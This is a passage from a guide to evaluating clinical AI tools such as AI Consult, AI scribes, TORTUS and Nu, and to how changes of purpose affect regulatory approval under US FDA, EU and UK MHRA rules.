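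Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Some adjustment makes sense, because one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others. But a result whose direction depends on the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. An NPR report, Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although it adds that this was not statistically significant. Readers could easily miss that the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment.

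The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. One of them told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Other results were more encouraging. Kenyan family doctors again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool, and the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups. Of the 1,000 red alerts they reviewed, the doctors considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But clinicians fully followed only a fifth of these alerts. Unlike in the first study, they had no extra incentives to use the tool, so the effect might be larger in a clinic that encourages its use more strongly. The trial took place in well-run private clinics, and the results might differ in rural public clinics.

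The trial's safety rules are a useful model for a pilot. An independent board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The researchers found that a settings error had given some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool. A pilot should therefore log who actually saw the output.

### A record that links comments to changes

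A team that collects comments needs a record of what it did about each one. The example below uses three problems from Penda's testing, induction period and clinician survey. The tests, decisions, owners and changed requirement for injections are illustrative.

| Field | Repeated alerts | Late advice | Injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| User comment | Closing one red alert brings up another | The advice arrives after I have moved on | I get a red alert for an injection even when I record that the patient vomits everything |
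| Hazard | Clinicians close alerts without reading them | The patient leaves with the wrong drug | The clinician switches to tablets that the patient can't keep down |
| Changed requirement | Closing an alert doesn't start a new check | The average response takes under three seconds | No red alert for an injection if the notes give a good reason for it |
| New test | Testers close 50 alerts while typing and count new checks | Engineers simulate the busiest hour at all clinics | The team runs 40 cases, half with a good reason for the injection and half without |
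| Decision | Release if there are no new checks | Release if 95% of responses also take under five seconds | Hold until the software still flags all 20 needless injections |
| Owner | Lead engineer | Head of IT | Head of clinical quality |

The test for injections includes needless injections because a fix for false alarms can easily make the tool miss errors. A change can also break something unrelated. Shah and colleagues, whose product is described below, therefore ran new versions on the same 823 cases before release and compared the scores.

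The record should include comments that the team rejects, with the reason for each rejection. If three clinicians make the same rejected comment in a month, the owner can see from the record that the decision needs review.

### When a comment means that the purpose is wrong

Most comments call for a fix. For example, clinicians told Penda that the first version's answers were too long, so Penda added a one-paragraph summary, which became the most popular option. The tool's task was still to answer clinicians who asked for help.

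Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that 99.5% of clinicians' ratings of the first version were positive. Yet after eight months, clinicians were using it in only 47% of visits. (Korom and colleagues put its uptake at about 60%.) Interviews suggested that clinicians often skipped it when they felt confident about a case. But a clinician who has overlooked something may feel just as confident as one who hasn't, and improving the tool's answers wouldn't help when clinicians didn't consult it. Penda therefore had to change the tool's task from answering questions to looking for errors in every visit.

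The ratings could not have revealed this, because clinicians who didn't press the button had nothing to rate. A team can look for such problems by asking whether the system would achieve its design goal if it did exactly what clinicians request in their comments. Shorter answers, for example, would not have helped Penda catch confident clinicians' errors. It is also a bad sign if clinicians agree with the output but never change a decision because of it.

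A new purpose creates new hazards, so the team has to repeat the earlier steps. With the second version of AI Consult, a clinician might treat the green tick as an all-clear, as some doctors seem to have done when stroke software sent no alert. In the first study, the doctors found treatment errors in about 34% of the visits that ended with a green result for treatment. Penda's audit of the first version couldn't have measured this hazard, because that version had no green tick.

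### What clinicians' comments miss

Two studies of software in everyday use show how little a team can learn from comments alone. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined comments on a scribe that, like TORTUS, drafts notes from consultations. Doctors wrote only 467 comments across 50,123 visits at a large US hospital system. Just 55 of the 470 doctors wrote any, and one of them wrote 151.

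The comments did reveal dangers. After the researchers removed those unrelated to safety, 18.5% of the rest concerned medication, such as wrong doses or misspelled drug names. Others described invented diagnoses, or statements that the scribe had attributed to the wrong person. But 17% concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often, so this doesn't show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at cardiology. The group of sleep comments remained even when the researchers limited each doctor to ten comments.

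Shah and colleagues studied Hyperscribe, which also listens to visits but turns them into separate entries in the health record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. They analysed 107 comments from September to December 2025 and sorted them into five themes, with some comments in more than one:

| Theme | Comments | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete entries | 42 | New methods for detecting instructions in the conversation |
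| Praise | 26 | None needed |
| Problems with controls | 22 | Separate play, pause and stop buttons |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | Users can specify the style they want |
| Statements attributed to the wrong person | 8 | New instructions to the model and a different transcription service |

In one case, the software had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. After the changes, the team received only two more comments about this kind of mistake.

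The team classified the result of each investigation using six categories, such as improvement, feature request and "customer education", which covers cases where the system worked as designed but the clinician expected something else. None of the categories is for doubts about the system's purpose. If many clinicians need the same education, the design may be at fault, so a team using this scheme should add a category for such doubts and send those comments to whoever is responsible for the purpose.

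Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while praise rose from 14% to 45%. The researchers, most of whom worked for the maker or had helped to evaluate the product, consider this evidence that their process works. They may well be right, since they can link particular complaints to particular fixes. But these figures are shares of comments, not error rates. If 20 clinicians report errors every month and the number who send praise rises from 5 to 45, the share of error reports falls from 80% to about 31%, even though the number of reports hasn't changed. The tests on stored cases are better evidence. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%, though most of the gain came when the team switched to newer models, not from its earlier changes to instructions and structure.

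Comments come only from people who notice a problem and take the time to report it. Suppose every 1,000 notes contain 50 errors. In the first month, clinicians notice 30 of them and report 10. Six months later the error rate is the same, but clinicians trust the software more and notice only 15. They are also used to correcting its mistakes, so they report only two. Reports have fallen by 80%, while unnoticed errors have risen from 20 to 35. As Dai and colleagues point out, a doctor who reports nothing may still have safety concerns.

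Patients' reactions can mislead in the same way. In the first study of AI Consult, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic and been happy to get one.

These problems are likely to be worse in a pilot, which has fewer users, many of them volunteers who like new software. If clinicians commented as rarely as in the scribe study, a pilot with 20 clinicians and 2,000 visits would produce about 19 comments from two or three people, and the team would learn almost nothing about what the others thought.

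The team should therefore have independent clinicians check a random sample of drafts against the recording or the patient's chart, whether or not anyone complained about them. It can also compare drafts with the final versions to find errors that clinicians corrected without reporting. It should also interview the clinicians who never comment, starting with those who have stopped using the system.

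## When a change of purpose requires new approval

A maker might learn from its usage logs that nurses are using a product meant for specialists, or a hospital might want to use a product for a new decision. Either way, someone has to work out whether the existing approval still holds. Four questions cover most of what they need to know:

1. Is the software a medical device under its new purpose?
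2. Does its risk class change?
3. Does the existing approval, or a predetermined change control plan, cover the change?
4. Who now carries the maker's duties?

The team should start by asking whether each function of the software is a medical device, because a function that isn't one has no device class and needs no device approval. For example, an electronic health record might both warn about drug interactions and measure tumours on scans. US law usually exempts the warning function, but the measurement function is a device.

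The same change can need approval in one country and not in another, so a company that sells in several countries has to check whether the change needs approval in each. The FDA's two-axis grid doesn't determine this, because it comes from a discussion paper and has no legal force.

### Which software US law exempts

In 2016 Congress took some CDS out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on this exemption. To qualify, software has to pass four tests, which the FDA calls Criteria 1 to 4:

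- **Input:** it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- **Information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- **Advice:** it supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
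- **Review:** it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

All four tests depend on what the software is intended to do, so a new purpose can end the exemption even if the code stays the same.

Every version of the skin-lesion tool in the earlier examples fails the input test, because each one analyses a picture. The FDA treats a single laboratory blood glucose result as medical information, but treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that lists treatment options for doctors could therefore become a device when its maker connects it to a sensor, even if the list looks the same.

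Whether software passes the review test depends largely on what the maker tells users. The FDA recommends describing the intended users and patients, the inputs, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and any information missing for the particular patient. One of its examples is software that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and doctors have enough time to think. The FDA still considers it a device because doctors can't find out exactly which information it uses, whether the training and validation data were independent, or what influenced a recommendation. Software with the same purpose but better documentation might be exempt.

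The exemption doesn't depend on whether the software uses AI. The FDA mentions AI only as one of the methods a maker might have to describe. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't explained how newer products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could qualify for the exemption.

The model that estimates a patient's chance of a urinary infection is a useful example. Suppose a company sells it, it reads only ordinary chart entries, and it shows doctors the basis for each estimate. Applying the FDA's guidance to several purposes gives these likely results:

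| Purpose | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors use the estimate to decide whose urine to test | No FDA review | The FDA's examples include risk scores and lists of tests for a doctor to consider |
| It suggests one antibiotic for the doctor to consider | No FDA review, if no other antibiotic is appropriate | The FDA is lenient about single recommendations |
| It warns that a patient may develop sepsis tonight | Device | The doctor has too little time to review the basis |
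| It sends its estimate to patients at home | Device | The user is not a health professional |
| It also analyses photographs of urine test strips | Device | It analyses an image |
| It orders the antibiotic itself | Device | It replaces the doctor's judgement |

### The leniency for a single recommendation

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options, so developers seemed to need a second option even when only one made sense. In January 2026 the FDA announced that it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria.

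Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that such software still fails the advice test. The FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules, and it could change its mind. A company that relies on this leniency therefore takes a risk that a company with a true exemption does not.

The FDA would apply this leniency to software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but not if the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't explained how developers should judge whether only one option is "clinically appropriate". If two antibiotics would work about equally well, software that names only one probably doesn't qualify. A developer who isn't sure can have the software list every reasonable option in order of preference, since the FDA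 accepts prioritised lists under the advice test.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

Law firms disagree about two other parts of the January 2026 guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and no longer automatically excludes software for time-critical decisions. But Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA moved this discussion to the review test, and Gonzalez and Newberger agree. Covington reports that the FDA also moved the limit on urgent decisions to the review test, and that the FDA's overall approach to such software stayed the same.

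The FDA still discusses automation bias under the review test, including both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It also says that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet this test, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Exempt software must pass all four tests, so software for urgent decisions is still a device.

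Arnold & Porter is right that the FDA dropped this limit from its explanation of the advice test. The FDA (2026) reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. But the change makes no practical difference to makers of urgent software. The leniency for single recommendations doesn't help them either, because it applies only to software that passes the other tests.

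It is harder to tell which decisions count as urgent. The FDA would regulate software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, but would not regulate software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant if that software meets the other conditions. The FDA also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, but doesn't specify how far ahead the software predicts. A company whose software predicts events over the next two weeks can't be sure whether the FDA would regulate the software, and should ask the agency before launch.

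Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single paper from 2004. The criticism of the guidance is fair, but the experiments in which researchers gave clinicians wrong advice support the concern better than that paper does. The FDA also claims that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. This is less certain, because time pressure didn't make the bias more common in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues.

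### Wellness products in the US

Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers can't use the CDS exemption. But under separate policies, the FDA doesn't enforce its device requirements for some low-risk products, including those meant only for general wellness.

A company's claims about a product can determine whether it is a medical device. In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP that the blood pressure feature of its wearable fitness tracker was a medical device. WHOOP replied that the feature was for wellness, not diagnosis. In January 2026 the FDA published new guidance on wellness products, and its examples include a similar wrist-worn product that estimates blood pressure. Such a product would become a medical device if its maker advertised it for detecting high blood pressure, even if the sensor and software stayed the same.

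Gonzalez and Newberger point out that a wellness product is allowed to tell users that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but not that their reading is abnormal. They expect this to confuse people, and they are probably right, because someone with a dangerously high reading might ignore a message that gives no reason to worry.

### When a US maker needs a new submission

Once software is a device, its maker generally needs a new marketing submission for any change that affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A change of purpose can rule out the comparison with that device, because devices with different intended uses aren't substantially equivalent. The maker then has to find another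 comparable device or use a more demanding process.

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker skip some of these submissions. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

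One of the FDA's examples is software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions. The maker tested it with one camera and has a plan to extend it to phones and tablets. The table shows which changes would need a new submission:

| Change | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Two new phones meet the plan's camera requirements, and the software performs equally well on them | No |
| The maker wants to use images from a thermographic (heat-sensing) camera, which the plan doesn't mention | Yes |
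| The maker wants to sell a version that tells patients whether to see a dermatologist | Yes |
| The software fails the plan's performance test on a new phone, and the maker wants to release it anyway | Probably |

(The last row applies the FDA's general rule about departures from a plan, and is not part of its example.)

The maker couldn't have avoided the submission for the patient version by including that version in the plan, because US law requires changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA also thinks most changes to a device's indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients it is for, are hard to assess in advance.

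This rule makes sense because the test for a new phone would miss some risks of home use. The test compares the software's accuracy on two sets of pictures, so a home version could pass even if users photographed the wrong mole or had nobody to call after a frightening result. The maker could add a study of home users to the plan, but the FDA would then be authorising the home version before anyone had seen the results.

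The rule has exceptions. A plan can cover retraining a model to work better for a subgroup of the original patients. It might also cover use with an additional device, even if this slightly changes the indications for use.

Retraining can also create a new purpose by accident. In another of the FDA's examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains the model under its plan and finds that the false alarm rate and sensitivity haven't changed, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability. An early warning leads to different decisions from an alarm, and the plan included no tests for it.

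A change that the plan mentions can still need a new submission if the maker tests it differently from how the plan specified. In the FDA's example of ventilator software, the maker had to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so the plan no longer covered the change. The FDA updated the guidance in August 2025, and the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report that the new version also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

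These rules apply to makers; in general, US law lets doctors use a lawfully sold device for a purpose its maker didn't state, although the maker may not promote that use. Under a 2021 FDA rule, a maker's knowledge that doctors use its device that way doesn't by itself give the device a new intended use. When some doctors treated the absence of a stroke alert as an all-clear, this alone didn't oblige the makers to seek approval for ruling out strokes. An advertisement that promised to "rule out blockages overnight" would have obliged them to seek it.

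### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a classification rule for software, known as Rule 11. It looks at the decisions that people make with the software's information:

| What a decision based on the software could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Lesser harm, if the decision concerns diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

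A similar rule covers software that monitors the body, and most other medical software is in class I. Makers of class I software usually declare for themselves that it meets the requirements. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in class IIa or higher.

The same model can therefore belong to different classes. If doctors use the infection model to decide whose urine to test, class IIa seems reasonable. If they use it to decide whether someone with possible sepsis needs treatment tonight, a wrong decision could kill the patient, which suggests class III. The rule doesn't specify how likely death has to be, so a maker and a notified body could disagree about the class.

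EU device law also covers people other than the original maker. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device that is already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has a similar rule. It puts most duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. Another company or a hospital can become the provider of a high-risk system in any of these ways:

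- It puts its own name on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification to the system, which can include an unplanned change to the purpose that the original assessment covered.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. The Act separately lists high-risk uses, including deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

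Suppose a hospital buys a general chatbot for drafting letters and then instructs it to rank emergency patients by urgency. The hospital has changed the chatbot's purpose and could become its provider. It would then need to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and make sure people can oversee it, among other duties. It is less clear whether one doctor who asks the chatbot about one patient has changed its purpose in this sense.

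The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply the necessary information. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital could then have all of a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out, so it should read the chatbot's terms before writing the new instructions.

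The EU has been revising both laws. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act's high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as emergency triage, and from August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. In December 2025 it proposed changes to the device rules, including Rule 11. Under that proposal, most of the AI Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Proposals can change a lot during negotiations, so a maker should check the dates and the classification rule in the latest official text of each law rather than in a guide from 2024 or 2025.

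### The United Kingdom: TORTUS and Nu

Great Britain regulates medical devices under rules from 2002, which also use classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The MHRA's AI Airlock tested how these rules apply to two products whose purpose could change: TORTUS, which drafts notes of consultations, and Nu, the health coach from Numan. The results come from a workshop, and the MHRA says they are not its policy.

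TORTUS's maker already declares it to be a class I medical device, so a new function might put it in a higher class. Numan sells Nu as a wellness tool, so a new function might make it a medical device.

The outputs below are invented to show where each product might cross the line:

| Product | Output | What the product is doing |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | "Patient reports thirst and weight loss. Doctor will check blood sugar." | Recording what people said |
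| TORTUS | "Possible type 1 diabetes", when nobody mentioned diabetes | Supporting a diagnosis |
| TORTUS | "Consider testing for ketones today" | Supporting a decision about care |
| Nu | "Ferritin shows how much iron your body has stored" | Giving general information |
| Nu | "Your ferritin is low, which may explain your tiredness" | Interpreting a personal result |
| Nu | "You have iron deficiency. Take an iron tablet every day." | Diagnosing and recommending treatment |

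The important change for TORTUS would be from recording the clinician's thinking to adding to it. According to the MHRA, a device allows "direct diagnosis", a legal term, if it makes a diagnosis independently or provides the decisive information for one, or if its maker claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks. A version of TORTUS that suggested diagnoses would probably meet this definition and need a higher device class.

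TORTUS could also go beyond its purpose without a new feature. In the AI Airlock's tests, a fifth of real notes showed possible signs of content outside that purpose, even with guardrails. If some of that content amounts to diagnostic suggestions, the maker has to remove it or seek approval. Workshop participants also thought that connecting TORTUS more closely to health records could make errors more serious, for example if a wrong allergy reaches the record that other doctors use. That would increase the risk even if the purpose stayed the same.

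For Nu, participants thought the key factor was whether it used personal medical data. Nu would remain a wellness tool if it explained in general terms what ferritin is. It would come close to being more than a wellness tool if it used someone's own blood results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or if Numan claimed that it could. Context also matters. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but participants thought it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

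Participants also thought that the wording "You have this disease" would probably make a product a medical device, while "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user and would not suggest medical advice. This distinction is a poor test, because a company could avoid regulation by adding the word "may". It also fits badly with the MHRA's description of direct diagnosis, under which an indicative diagnosis may be enough if the user is a layperson. The participants themselves thought that disclaimers were insufficient and that a product's actual function and risks should decide its status. On that view, Nu's message about tiredness probably makes Nu a medical device, with or without the word "may".

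Workshop participants couldn't settle some cases from the current rules, such as whether telling users that they are anaemic, rather than that they have low iron, is a direct diagnosis. Numan would be wise to get the MHRA's view before it releases the blood test feature.

### Change control plans in the UK

A change control plan probably wouldn't help either company. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, from a second workshop in February 2026, explains that UK law doesn't yet formally provide for these plans, although the MHRA supports their use. Participants thought plans should not cover a change of intended purpose or an increase in risk class, but their views are not MHRA policy.

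They also agreed that extending a product from adults to children would probably be a big enough change to need reassessment, and most thought the same about moving from professionals to laypeople. They thought reducing human oversight was more likely to need reassessment than keeping it the same. For software that summarises NHS records with a language model, they thought a plan could cover small changes to the model's instructions, but usually not a switch to a different version of the underlying model.

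A vague purpose makes these judgements harder. If a product is for "all patients", its maker can argue that children were always included, even if it tested the product only on adults. Participants therefore wanted makers to describe the purpose precisely enough for others to recognise a change.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows an update if sensitivity falls by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. Five updates could each pass this test while sensitivity falls from 97% to 92%. The maker can prevent this by comparing every update with the version the regulator originally assessed, as the FDA does in its example of the intensive care alarm. Makers also need to consider added features together. They could list everything added since the last assessment and ask whether someone seeing the whole product for the first time would describe its purpose the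 same way.

### Who should answer for a new use?

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies commented on the FDA's discussion paper. One of the main disputes is over who should be responsible when something goes wrong.

Vaidya reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. A small hospital usually can't inspect the training data or run its own trial, and it may not know when the underlying model changes. If the hospital were responsible for safety and performance, it could only guess at the risk it was accepting.

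Makers can reply that they tested their product for a particular purpose and can't vouch for uses they never intended and may not know about. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to evaluate devices "under defined intended-use conditions" and to identify where a device performs reliably and where it doesn't. This is a sensible way to decide what to test, but it doesn't settle who should be responsible when people use the device under other conditions.

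Both sides have a point. Suppose the company sold the infection model for choosing whose urine to test, and the hospital then used it to start antibiotics. If the model misses infections because of a mistake in its training, the company should be responsible. But if a patient without an infection has an allergic reaction to an antibiotic, the hospital should be responsible because it chose to treat patients based on the model's flags, a decision the company might not have known about.

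The company would share the responsibility if a sales representative had suggested the new use, or if the company had seen it in the usage logs for a year and done nothing. If it did not, a maker could state a narrow purpose, sell the product to people who obviously want it for something else, and blame them for any harm.

Responsibility for unintended but predictable misuse is harder to assign. Participants in the second MHRA workshop thought makers should account for reasonably foreseeable misuse when they manage risks. They also thought makers are responsible for designing systems that support meaningful review, not just for putting a person nominally in charge.

 

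It seems fair to apply this to the stroke alerts. A tired doctor could easily take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient had not had a stroke, so the makers should have designed the software and its training with that in mind. Hospitals still had to make sure a radiologist read every scan.

However, holding developers responsible for every possible use would go too far, because they might refuse to sell to small hospitals or restrict their products so tightly that doctors use a general chatbot instead.

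The EU's approach seems better in principle than the American one, because it assigns the duties to whoever changes the purpose. In the US, a hospital's doctors can adopt a new use that the maker doesn't promote, and device law may not require anyone to test that use. But the EU's approach works only if the hospital can get the information it needs from the original maker.

Before changing a model's purpose, a hospital should describe the new use to the maker in writing and ask whether the current approval covers it. If it doesn't, the two should agree on who will seek approval, who will test the new use and who will monitor it. A contract can divide the work and the costs, but it can't cancel either party's duties to a regulator. If the maker won't support the new use or share what it knows about the model's limits, the hospital should go ahead only if it can do the testing itself.
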